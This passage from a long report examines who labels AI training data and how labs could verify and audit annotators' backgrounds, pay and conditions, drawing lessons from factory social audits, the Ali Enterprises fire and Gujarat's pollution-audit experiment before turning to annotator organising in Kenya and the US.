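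| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | People with relevant expertise | Genuine qualifications, and that the qualified person did the work |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat words from a popular song? | A sample that reflects the community | Where the annotators came from, and that it removed nobody for unusual views |
| Authority to decide | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election? | A random, representative group | How it drew the group, and that it followed the result |

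Gold questions and agreement between annotators are reasonable tests for the first two purposes. Coyne advises against using either test for the other two, because a representative group ought to contain people who disagree with the designers and with each other. A vendor that removes annotators for low agreement may therefore improve a dataset of medical facts but make a survey of public opinion less representative.

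### A pool chosen for agreement

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, is a clear example of the extension model. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They tested prospective annotators partly on how often the annotators agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent.

A cut-off like this can greatly change the make-up of a pool. Suppose that all applicants judge 50 test items carefully and honestly, but half of them tend to agree with the researchers 80 per cent of the time and the other half 70 per cent. About 81 per cent of the first group will reach the cut-off, but only 22 per cent of the second. People who think more like the researchers will then outnumber the others by nearly four to one.

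OpenAI's researchers were open about whose preferences they were using. Anthropic's researchers took a different approach in the same year, letting annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and not filtering them by agreement. Coyne is concerned about labs that mix the two approaches by selecting annotators for agreement and then presenting their labels as the public's view. Such a lab makes a false claim about its annotators and also appears to pass some of its responsibility for the model on to the public.

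### How much the group matters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn different things from different groups. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who gave 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers to prompts about gender. The researchers then trained seven fairly small models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and scored the models' answers with GPT-4o-mini.

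Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings outscored those trained on Black participants' by a similar margin. These results don't show whose feedback was better. Black and conservative participants had rated the same answers higher for emotional awareness, so models trained on their ratings may have learned a more generous standard than the one GPT-4o-mini used to score them.

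Individuals disagreed much more widely than these gaps suggest. Only about three people rated each answer, yet their ratings differed 85 per cent of the time. Within each group, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing that an annotator is a woman or a conservative therefore does little to help a lab predict how they will rate a particular answer.

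How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made more difference than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 24 points compared with the untrained models, while training on the average rating for each answer cut it by 23, on the majority's rating by 16, and on unanimous ratings alone by 4. The last result may reflect a shortage of data, because only about 15 per cent of the answers had unanimous ratings. A shortage can't easily explain the difference between averages and majorities, because both methods give each answer a single rating. That 7-point gap is twice the gap between women's and men's feedback.

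In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) used eight datasets of safety ratings to calculate how much of the variation in strictness between individual annotators their backgrounds could explain. Demographic traits such as age, gender and ethnicity explained about 5 per cent on average. The cultural zone of an annotator's country, based on the World Values Survey, also explained about 5 per cent on average, but one dataset at 18 per cent raises that figure, and the median is nearer 3 per cent.

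The same study found that roughly 10 per cent of items were culturally sensitive, meaning that a majority in exactly one of four groups of countries would probably judge them unsafe. The researchers grouped countries by whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression. For example, none of the eight annotators from secular, self-expressive countries found an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. A lab that recruited only from secular, self-expressive countries would have marked the comment safe.

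These two findings are compatible. The 5 per cent figures describe how strict people are overall, so they miss differences that cancel out. If religious annotators are stricter about insults to the Church and more lenient about something else, their average may be close to everyone else's. A lab could reasonably use a convenient pool for most items and pay for a broad one for items on which cultures are likely to disagree. The 10 per cent figure is rough, though, because a group could be included with only three annotators. Under a stricter statistical threshold, the share falls to about 3 per cent.

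It is harder to show that a diverse pool produces a better chatbot. PRISM, a dataset from 2023, contains ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of them to compare four models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, people rated a model trained on everyone's pooled feedback 4.3 points above the original. A model that was also adapted to the individual scored another 1.5 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came without personal tailoring, but the experiment doesn't show that diversity caused it, because no model was trained on the same amount of feedback from a narrow pool. Much of the pooled model's advantage was also associated with its longer answers.

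Diverse annotators can't express different preferences if they have to choose between similar answers. If both answers are secular, for example, the choice can't show the lab that an annotator wanted a more traditional one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a Meta study of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries, found that people's preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 leading models. The researchers therefore changed how they generated the candidate answers before collecting 233,319 comparisons for a public dataset called Community Alignment.

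Even training aimed at a particular country can fail to make a model represent its people better. *Population Fidelity* (2026), which measures how well models represent populations, compared fine-tuned models with their original versions for each demographic group. Fine-tuning for German culture improved the match in 42.5 per cent of these comparisons and worsened it in 49.7 per cent. The results for Mexican culture were similar. Proof that a lab's annotators are German is therefore not enough to show that its model reflects German opinion.

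### Can a model stand in for missing annotators?

A lab could avoid some recruitment by asking a language model to judge as a Kenyan grandmother or a young German conservative would, but so far this works poorly. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on three datasets. Only one dataset had judgments from all four cultural groups, and on it the models did not consistently beat a rule that calls every item unsafe. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each returning participant. Given the same conversations, it picked the person's favourite model 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Perfect prediction wasn't possible, because people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite only 69 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o was well below that level too.

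The errors may also be worst for the groups a lab is most likely to lack among its annotators. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that telling instruction-tuned models to adopt a demographic profile brought their judgments closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially about offensiveness. A more promising use of models is to pick out items on which cultures might disagree and send those to human annotators. Saakyan and colleagues had moderate success with this.

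### Removing annotators changes the answer

A lab also shapes its annotator pool after recruitment by deciding whose labels to discard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

They used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Each annotator's inconsistency on a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, was

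inconsistency = variance of their ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random selection of their own ratings

The researchers split the annotators at the median for consistency and repeatedly drew five at a time, as a lab with a small budget might. Compared with drawing from everyone, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline percentage seems to combine both sets of changes. If so, removing the less consistent half changes about one verdict in nine. Some borderline verdicts would also change if a lab removed half its annotators at random.

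The direction of the change matters more than the exact percentage. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so a lab that keeps only those annotators will train a stricter model, though it might think it has only removed noise.

This measure of inconsistency can also penalise good judgment. An annotator who gives every prompt about weapons 90 and every prompt about privacy 20 looks perfectly consistent, because their ratings don't vary within a theme. Another annotator might judge each prompt separately and give some in both themes 90 and others 20. Their ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole set, so they look inconsistent, although they may have read more carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

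A demographic summary of the pool probably wouldn't reveal any of this. Age, ethnicity, politics and the other traits the researchers tested did little to predict who was inconsistent. A lab could remove half its annotators and change what counts as safe, yet publish nearly the same demographic table as before. An auditor therefore needs the removal rule, the discarded labels, and a comparison of the verdicts with and without those labels. Auditing the InstructGPT cut-off, or a vendor that suspends people after failed gold questions, requires the same evidence.

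### Who is at the keyboard

All of this assumes that the lab knows who its annotators are. Vendors that pay local market rates give annotators a strong reason to misstate where they live. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth to nationality because people with more than one nationality may report the one that earns the highest wage.

Some people go further and rent an account in a richer country. When AlgorithmWatch investigated this black market, a seller with a Kenyan phone number began opening an Outlier account with the details of a reporter posing as a Spanish resident. The seller hid his location with a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through a home connection in another country. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. The ID check might not have exposed the arrangement, since a real account owner could upload a genuine document and then let someone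 else do the work.

Account owners split the earnings with the workers who use their accounts. A man in Kenya said he received half of what a Canadian owner's account earned, and the reporters attracted interest with an offer of 40 per cent. If an account pays $35 an hour, the rate one seller quoted, the vendor's records will show $35 going to a European while the annotator gets perhaps $17. Account fraud can therefore falsify evidence about pay as well as about who the annotators are.

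Nobody outside the vendors can say how common this is. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups illicitly selling access to accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the outlet contacted it. But the number of groups is a poor guide to the number of working accounts, particularly because some sellers take the money and deliver nothing, as AlgorithmWatch found when it paid one $100.

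False expertise raises similar problems. Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme was supposed to supply Google with specialists, but internal documents obtained by Inc. and described by Futurism indicate that it was flooded with spam. Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* repeats an allegation by the media outlet Africa Uncensored that Scale kept well-qualified "AI tutors" idle while low-paid workers did the tasks. The allegation is unproven, but checking CVs alone wouldn't detect such a practice, because a list of real doctors doesn't show that a doctor wrote a particular label.

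Each common check leaves a gap of this kind.

| Check | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and phone number at sign-up | Invented people | A real person who rents out an account |
| Blocking known VPNs (services that disguise location) | Cheap attempts to hide a country | Residential proxies |
| Face checks during work | An owner who has handed over the account | An owner who passes the check and forwards the task |
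| Confirming a degree or licence | Invented qualifications | Someone else using a qualified person's account |

Vendors do catch some fraud. One organiser in Kenya told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he couldn't work out how. Outlier said it combines identity verification with "real-time behavioral signals", but gave no figures for how many false accounts it finds or misses.

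Measures to verify annotators and prevent cheating can also harm honest annotators. noyb has complained about Outlier's identity checks, and DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, says Outlier keeps some of the data from them for up to two years. Business Insider found that Scale had tried to curb cheating by barring people in some countries from projects, which excludes honest people there and makes the pool less diverse. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale left documents open to anyone with the link, including some that listed contractors' email addresses and labelled people as suspected cheats. Other records showed that Scale had banned some contractors by mistake.

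### What datasets record

Most datasets include too little information about their annotators for anyone to test claims about them. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both demographics and a geographical trait such as country of birth, and found eight. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness has no demographic labels. HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, at first gave only the mean of five annotators' scores. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), its developers later released the individual scores, which let outsiders see how much the annotators disagreed and try other ways of combining their scores.

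PRISM is far more detailed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists its fields as age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence, and familiarity with language models. Community Alignment records country, language, age, gender and education. These records are useful for research, but they are mostly self-reported.

Detailed records can also identify people. Six age bands, three gender categories and 75 countries make 1,350 combinations, almost as many as PRISM has participants. Adding five levels of education makes 6,750, so many participants would be the only person with their combination. A colleague who knew they had taken part could then find their records even if the names were removed.

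### What a lab could publish, and how to confirm it

A lab could avoid most of that risk by publishing separate totals for each trait and merging small groups. For each dataset it could disclose:

- what the labels are for, and how it chose the annotators
- the share of labels from each country, language and broad age group
- how it checked location and qualifications, and what share of the labels those checks covered
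- how many annotators it removed, why, and how many majority verdicts changed as a result.

The shares should be given for labels as well as people. If 50 out of 1,000 annotators supplied half the labels, readers could learn little about what the model learned from by looking at a table of all 1,000. Individual labels with random identifiers for the annotators would be even more useful, but access may have to be private and limited to vetted researchers, especially if annotators wrote prompts about their own lives.

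Outsiders can't confirm such a table from the labels alone. If background explains only about a twentieth of the variation in people's strictness, Kenyans using Spanish accounts may produce labels much like those of Spaniards. An outsider could recruit a new sample in Spain and compare its answers with the original labels on culturally sensitive items, where a difference is most likely to show. A mismatch would justify an investigation, but the original annotators might have lived elsewhere even if the answers matched.

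Stronger proof requires an auditor with access to the vendor's records. The auditor could pick labels at random and trace each one to an account, a login, a payment and a person. They could then interview that person privately, ask how the work was done and have them judge a few similar items. Starting from labels instead of a staff list would reveal whether the vendor's listed experts actually did the work. If the auditor traced 300 random labels and found none falsely attributed, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the labels were, provided the interviews reliably exposed people who had rented out their accounts.

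The auditor would also need to know that the lab had supplied the right dataset. Before the audit, the lab could publish a cryptographic hash of the label file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would stop the lab from replacing awkward labels after learning which ones the auditor had picked. To show that the same file trained the released model, the lab would also have to show the auditor its training records.

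## Why factory audits missed violations, and whether annotation differs

An auditor who traces labels back to annotators still has to get honest answers from them, which private inspectors have struggled to do in factories for decades. Their inspections, called social audits, cover a supplier's labour conditions, and the supplier or one of its customers usually pays for the audit.

In August 2012, the Italian company RINA certified that Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, met SA8000, a standard covering subjects including wages, working hours, child labour, and health and safety. The factory mainly made cheap jeans for the German retailer KiK. Three weeks later, it caught fire with about 660 people in the main building, and more than 250 people died. Survivors described barred windows and locked emergency exits.

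RINA had subcontracted the inspection to a local firm, RI&CA, and never sent its own employees to Karachi, according to The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012). The factory passed the safety part of the inspection, though a supervisor who had worked there for 18 months said he had never taken part in a fire drill. It also passed the part on hours and pay, though workers described weeks of 60 hours or more and some 24-hour shifts, and few earned the living wage that SA8000 requires.

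Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, visited the factory in July, within weeks of RI&CA's inspection. He was working for a European clothing company that was thinking of placing orders. He found a locked fire exit, as he had in 2010 and 2011, and violations of the minimum wage. Managers showed him forms on which employees had apparently signed for safety training, but the employees told him they had never had the training or signed the forms. When he confronted the owners, they said they didn't care whether he passed them, because they had SA8000. (RINA hadn't yet awarded it.)

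Ordinary methods, such as trying a door and talking to employees, were therefore enough to find serious problems. RINA (2018) maintains that the factory complied with the standard during the audit but no longer did by the time of the fire. This could be true of the exits, because a manager can unlock a door in seconds. In Clean Clothes Campaign's *Accountability for the Ali Enterprises Factory Fire*, one worker says that fire extinguishers appeared only when auditors came. But a certificate that is accurate only on audit days is no use to a buyer. KiK's own checks did no better. In KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi [Pakistan]* (2014), the retailer says that an independent company audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety problems were left.

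Pakistani courts convicted two men of starting the fire, but the Supreme Court acquitted them in June 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026), so the cause is in doubt again. The exits mattered whatever the cause. ECCHR's *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany* reports a computer simulation in which a few more exits, accessible stairways and clear signs would have saved many lives. (ECCHR, a human rights organisation, supported a lawsuit against KiK by a survivor and victims' relatives.)

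### What nearly 17,000 audits show

One disaster can't show how often audits go wrong. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, using records from 2004 to 2009 from one of the world's largest social auditing companies. The audits reported an average of 6.5 violations each, in areas such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and safety.

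They then compared different audits of the same factory, allowing for the year, the number of auditors and other differences, so that a bad factory wouldn't make its auditors look strict. The auditing company said it chose teams mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending its toughest auditors to the worst factories.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
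| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team is all female, instead of all male | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all male | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor has taken seven more courses | About one more |
| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

The data can't show exactly why these differences arise. Auditors told the researchers that most factories have mainly female workers, who speak more openly to women. A returning auditor may look for the same problems as last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. Teams with more experience also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before.

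Each effect is small, but they add up. If they multiply, as the statistical model assumes, a mixed team of newcomers paid by the buyer would report about 21 per cent more violations than an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier:

1.07 / (0.96 × 0.92) ≈ 1.21

Even the better team could miss most violations. Short and colleagues compared auditors with one another, because nobody knows the factories' true conditions, so a violation that every auditor missed did not affect the results. They also left out workers' right to organise, because auditors interpret it differently in different countries.

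The result for unannounced visits is surprising, since critics often blame advance notice for missed violations. Notice may make little difference if a factory keeps false records and coached workers ready all year. Or it may matter mainly for a few serious violations, such as hidden child workers, which would barely change a count that also includes violations involving toilets and emergency lighting.

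### Coaching, false records and missing workers

Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) describes how factories prepare for auditors. The nonprofit's investigators interviewed garment workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar away from work and without their employers' knowledge. At most of nearly 20 worksites, workers described attempts to deceive auditors. Workers at almost all of the sites in India and Myanmar said managers hid adolescents on the premises or told them to stay away during audits. In Malaysia, recruiters coached foreign workers to lie about the fees they had paid to get their jobs, and gave them inaccurate receipts. Some workers helped with the deception because they feared losing their jobs if buyers cancelled orders.

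Transparentem doesn't claim that every factory does this. Its investigators didn't ask everyone about audits. Three manufacturing groups and two factories denied the findings. But larger studies suggest that the problem is common. Transparentem cites research by Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University, who examined more than 40,000 audits in 12 countries and found that 45 per cent relied on unreliable or falsified information. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, 40 per cent described meeting workers whose answers seemed coached.

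Auditors also miss abuses that leave no paperwork to falsify. *Fig Leaf for Fashion*, a report for the Clean Clothes Campaign (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019), cites surveys by the audit firm Elevate in India in 2018, in which 28 per cent of workers had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. Elevate's auditors identified inhumane treatment, a broader category, in 0.8 per cent of audits there. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of workers and the second a share of audits. But an audit covers a whole factory, so if roughly a quarter of workers have seen harassment, auditors should be finding it in most sizeable factories.

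### How much a frightened workforce can hide

Fear can defeat an audit even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose that a factory underpays one worker in ten, and an auditor interviews 30 people chosen at random from a large workforce. If each underpaid worker would tell the auditor with probability s, the chance of hearing about the underpayment at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.1s)³⁰

Suppose one worker in ten has experienced a violation, and an auditor interviews 30 workers chosen at random. If each affected worker has a 0.8 probability of disclosing it, the auditor has a 92 per cent chance of hearing about the violation at least once. If fear cuts that probability to 0.05, the auditor's chance falls to 14 per cent. Interviewing another 30 workers raises it only to 26 per cent, and the auditor would need about 500 interviews in total to get back to 92 per cent.

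A buyer also learns almost nothing from a clean report if workers are afraid to speak. Suppose the buyer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the factory underpays one worker in ten, and suppose workers never make false complaints. A clean report should lower that estimate to about 8 per cent if workers speak freely, but only to about 46 per cent if they are frightened.

### Whose interests audits serve

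Auditors compete for customers, which gives them a reason to be lenient. At Ali Enterprises this incentive was unusually direct, because the Pakistani government offered factories up to 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards an SA8000 inspection but paid the full amount only if the factory passed. In 2011, the nonprofit that runs SA8000 advised three certification firms to stop accepting the money unless they could show they were impartial. Two stopped, but RINA's Pakistani partner continued. Its inspections led to 118 certificates between 2007 and 2012, while a larger competitor awarded 46 in Pakistan over a period twice as long.

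Buyers have interests of their own. For *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime*, LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne (2017) surveyed 31 suppliers at a Chinese trade fair and interviewed 38 auditors and consumer goods companies in North America and Britain. They found that brands decide when, where and how auditors inspect. Many brands audit only their direct suppliers, or some of them, and expect those suppliers to check their own subcontractors, but many of the suppliers surveyed said they did no such checks. Some factories secretly moved work to other sites, and auditors had no power to follow it there or to make a manager open a locked drawer.

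LeBaron and colleagues conclude that audits mainly protect the brands' reputations and a business model that depends on cheap, fast production. On this view, better methods won't help much, because the companies that pay for audits don't want to find everything. That would explain why such well-known flaws have lasted for decades. But motives are hard to infer from interviews, and buyers clearly differ. The company that sent Shaikh to Ali Enterprises, for example, apparently wanted to know the truth.

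Secrecy makes it harder to tell those buyers apart. Auditors usually report only to the client, so one buyer can discover a locked exit without the others hearing about it. If RI&CA and Shaikh had both published their reports in July 2012, anyone comparing them would have seen the contradiction. Even after the fire, RINA refused to release the inspection report. Survivors and campaigners later complained to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints about multinationals. RINA denied any breach and refused to sign the settlement, according to the OECD. It also refused to let the office publish the conciliator's report, according to the office's final statement (Italy National Contact Point, 2020).

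Finally, a buyer's prices and deadlines may encourage the violations that an audit finds. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2016 International Labour Organization study in which 81 per cent of textile, clothing, leather and footwear suppliers had sold goods below cost, mainly to secure future orders. Only a quarter of buyers were willing to pay more when minimum wages rose, and suppliers waited an average of 12 weeks for the higher price. An auditor who finds unpaid overtime will normally tell the factory to stop it and not ask whether the factory could have met the buyer's deadline at the agreed price without it.

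### The case for repairing audits

Defenders of audits can reasonably reply that most of these problems come from bad rules, and that different rules would produce honest auditors. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules were already strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for false reports.

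*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that audits of plants in Gujarat worked badly despite a rule requiring auditors to rotate. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take all the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers. Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors, which may help but was not enough in Gujarat.

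The researchers and the state regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half of them, chosen at random within each region, had audits under new rules:

- The experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Technical staff made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
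- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading met the legal limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the old rules led auditors to misreport, rather than simply attracting dishonest ones. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up.

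Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The results are also hard to apply to labour. A technician can measure the same pollutant at the same chimney again, but a second interviewer will meet the same frightened workers as the first. Social auditors can also only report what they find, without the Gujarat regulator's power to close a plant.

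The direct evidence that social audits improve working conditions is weaker. Short and colleagues found that auditors recorded 0.9 fewer violations in a factory's second audit than in its first, 2.2 fewer in its third and 2.8 fewer in its fourth. Factories may have fixed the problems or learned to hide them. LeBaron and colleagues accept that some studies find limited improvements in certain sectors, though not across all issues. Boudreau's trial of safety committees in Bangladesh is better evidence, but it involved much closer enforcement than a typical audit does.

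On this evidence, Gujarat's rules would probably help most with violations that an outsider can measure again, such as a blocked staircase or a missing payment, and least with harassment and threats.

### How the causes apply to annotation

More of an annotator's work can be measured this way. A platform can log when each person opens and submits a task, and if the lab receives those times with the labels, it has its own copy that the vendor can't secretly change. Annotators also have bank statements showing what they were paid. A vendor that falsified its records would have to make them agree with those of its customer and its workers, while a factory that keeps two sets of books has to fool only the auditor.

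Suppose a platform paid an annotator for 25 hours in one week. The lab's file contains 300 labels from that person, with an average of seven minutes between opening and submitting a task, or 35 hours in total. The annotator might have left some tasks open during breaks. But if most people on the project have a similar gap between logged and paid time, the auditor should suspect that the vendor is underpaying them.

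Advance notice is therefore less of a problem when auditing the conditions of people who work at home. A vendor can tidy its office before an inspection, but it can't change how it has already treated people. After arriving, the auditor can pick several past weeks at random and check the records, provided the vendor has kept them. An audit contract should require vendors to keep these records because they might otherwise delete them. Teleperformance, for example, told a former moderator that it had deleted his attendance data. In staffed offices, notice matters as much as it does in factories, at least for how managers behave.

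Accurate logs can also leave out the hours in dispute. Many annotators in the US union survey waited unpaid for tasks to appear, and a timer that starts with the first task won't record that wait. An auditor who relied on the timer alone would conclude that everyone had received full pay, so auditors still need to ask people what the records leave out. Software that measures activity can instead count time that nobody worked, as when colleagues at Appen clicked an absent annotator's mouse.

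Annotators may be even more afraid than factory workers to answer an auditor's questions. When a factory manager fires someone who complained, coworkers usually see it happen and can guess why. A platform can close an annotator's account without notice or stop offering them tasks, and other annotators may never find out. The EU's new rules on account closures don't protect people working outside the EU. Non-disclosure agreements may also leave annotators unsure whether they can legally talk to an auditor.

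Kelly and colleagues found that most of the factory audits they examined didn't normally include interviews away from the site. Annotators who work from home would be easy to interview off-site without a supervisor seeing who takes part, as long as the auditor uses a phone or another device that the vendor's monitoring software can't record.

A larger sample also helps. Interviewing 500 people would halt work at many factories, but 500 replies to an online survey isn't many for a platform with hundreds of thousands of freelancers. In the earlier example, 500 replies would restore the chance of detecting underpayment to 92 per cent even if only one victim in 20 spoke up. The auditor would have to draw names at random from payment records and contact people directly, because a vendor that forwards the invitation can choose who receives it. Those with the most to fear may still be the least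 likely to reply.

Hidden subcontracting is a more serious problem in annotation than in clothing, because an annotator can pass on work by sharing a password, while a factory has to transport cloth and find sewing machines. People who rent accounts in other countries resemble the adolescents whom factories hide during audits, because their presence is a violation. They may earn half of what the records say, but they can't complain without admitting that they are using someone else's account. An audit of a vendor's registered annotators would never reach them, but one that traced a random sample of labels back to the people who made them might. An audit limited to the lab's direct vendor will also miss people who work for staffing agencies or partner organisations, just as clothing audits miss subcontracted workers when a brand inspects only its direct suppliers.

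Secrecy is probably also worse in annotation. After a factory fire, reporters can search the building for brand labels, but annotation work rarely leaves such evidence of who the client was. Two labs could audit the same vendor and reach opposite conclusions, as RI&CA and Shaikh did in Karachi, without either learning that they disagreed.

Who pays the auditor should be the easiest cause to fix. Several large companies buy from many of the same vendors, so they could pay into a common fund that assigns auditors at random and sends other auditors to repeat a fifth of the checks, as in Gujarat. Judging by the figures from Short and colleagues, it is better for the lab to pay, as in Fairwork's certification programme, than for the vendor to pay, but a lab that hopes to display a badge still has a reason to want a favourable audit. A fund would also need the power to punish violations. The labs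 could agree to stop sending work to a vendor that refuses to repay its annotators, but no regulator would force them to do so.

Low prices and tight deadlines can cause violations in annotation as they do in clothing, but an auditor can check for this more easily in annotation. If a lab pays a dollar for a preference label, the low end of Lambert's range, and each label takes eight minutes, annotators can earn at most $7.50 an hour, even if the vendor keeps nothing. Paying them $15 an hour would require at least $2 a label, plus enough to cover the vendor's costs and the annotators' waiting time. An auditor could calculate this from the contract and the time records of a pilot before interviewing anyone. If the price makes the promised wage impossible, the lab is at least partly responsible for the underpayment, and telling the vendor to improve its payroll won't solve the problem.

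### Testing an annotation audit

Labs test annotators with gold questions, and they could test auditors in a similar way. Researchers would recruit annotators on 40 projects to privately record all the time they spend working, waiting and training over a month. Comparing these records with payslips would show which projects underpaid people. Auditors would then inspect all 40 projects without knowing the results.

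Suppose 20 of the projects turned out to have underpaid their workers, and a competent audit should detect at least 80 per cent of them. An audit with an 80 per cent detection rate would find 12 or fewer of the 20 only about 3 per cent of the time, while one with a 50 per cent rate would do so about 87 per cent of the time. A result of 12 or fewer would therefore be good evidence that the audit wasn't working. The 20 fairly paid projects matter too, because without them an auditor who reported underpayment everywhere would get a perfect score.

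The researchers would only need to document what vendors were already doing, so they wouldn't have to create any violations. Afterwards, they should make sure people received the money they were owed. They would also have to protect the annotators who kept records. A lab could help by confirming in writing that non-disclosure agreements don't cover pay and hours, and by barring its vendors from closing accounts without its approval during the study.

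The same projects could test how much fear affects what annotators tell auditors. For half of the projects, chosen at random, the vendor would arrange the interviews, as factories commonly do. For the rest, the auditors would contact annotators privately and tell them about the protection for their accounts. If auditors found many more of the known violations in the second group, labs would have a strong reason to stop relying on interviews that vendors arrange.

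A rougher check doesn't need private records. Suppose auditors identify 40 underpaid annotators at a vendor, a separate survey identifies 60, and 20 people are on both lists. The auditors found a third of the survey's cases. If the two searches were independent, the auditors' 40 cases would also be about a third of the total, so the total would be about 120. But frightened annotators would probably avoid both the auditors and the survey, so the true total is likely to be higher than 120 and the auditors' success rate lower than a third.

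## Could worker-run monitoring work for annotation?

Worker-driven monitoring is meant to reach workers who are too frightened to speak to an ordinary auditor. On Florida's farms and in Bangladesh's clothing factories, it relied on a few powerful buyers, workers with their own organisations, contact between those workers, a credible threat that bad suppliers would lose orders, and protection from reprisal. Annotation clearly has powerful buyers. Its organised workers are few and scattered, and several have lost their jobs after speaking up.

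### Who is organising

The founders of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi had trained thousands of newcomers and still had their contact details, according to Arets in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. Most annotators lack this advantage. Ten of the founders formed a group at the end of 2023. They wanted a trade union but found it hard to set one up in Kenya, so they launched an association in early 2025. It gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and 800 within months. Most keep their membership secret because they fear the platforms will punish them.

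The association has drafted a code of conduct for employers with Kenya's labour and IT ministries, among others. Rojas lists its demands in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*: a contract with fair pay, freedom of association, breaks, and psychological support for people who see harmful material. The notice for *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up*, a 2025 talk by Kinyua, the association's president, describes the code as voluntary, so a vendor can ignore it without losing orders.

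One vendor, CloudFactory, has slightly improved its terms. It used to pay its freelancers in Nairobi only for the hours they worked, and those who fell ill had no guarantee of work when they returned. It now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta*. The association's campaign may have helped, though the company could have had other reasons.

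The African Content Moderators Union, which grew out of conditions at Sama, has probably done the most monitoring. Its members helped design the questionnaire on African working conditions and supported the requests for contracts and payslips. But, as Pidoux and colleagues acknowledge, all five members of its steering committee had left the companies they were studying, so they know how those workplaces used to operate but can't observe current conditions.

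In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union supported the Appen annotators who won a pay rise to $14.50 an hour, the clearest gain any of these groups has made. It also organised at GlobalLogic, which had about 1,400 annotators on a Google contract, according to The Nation (2025). In April 2025 workers there published a letter demanding more equal pay.

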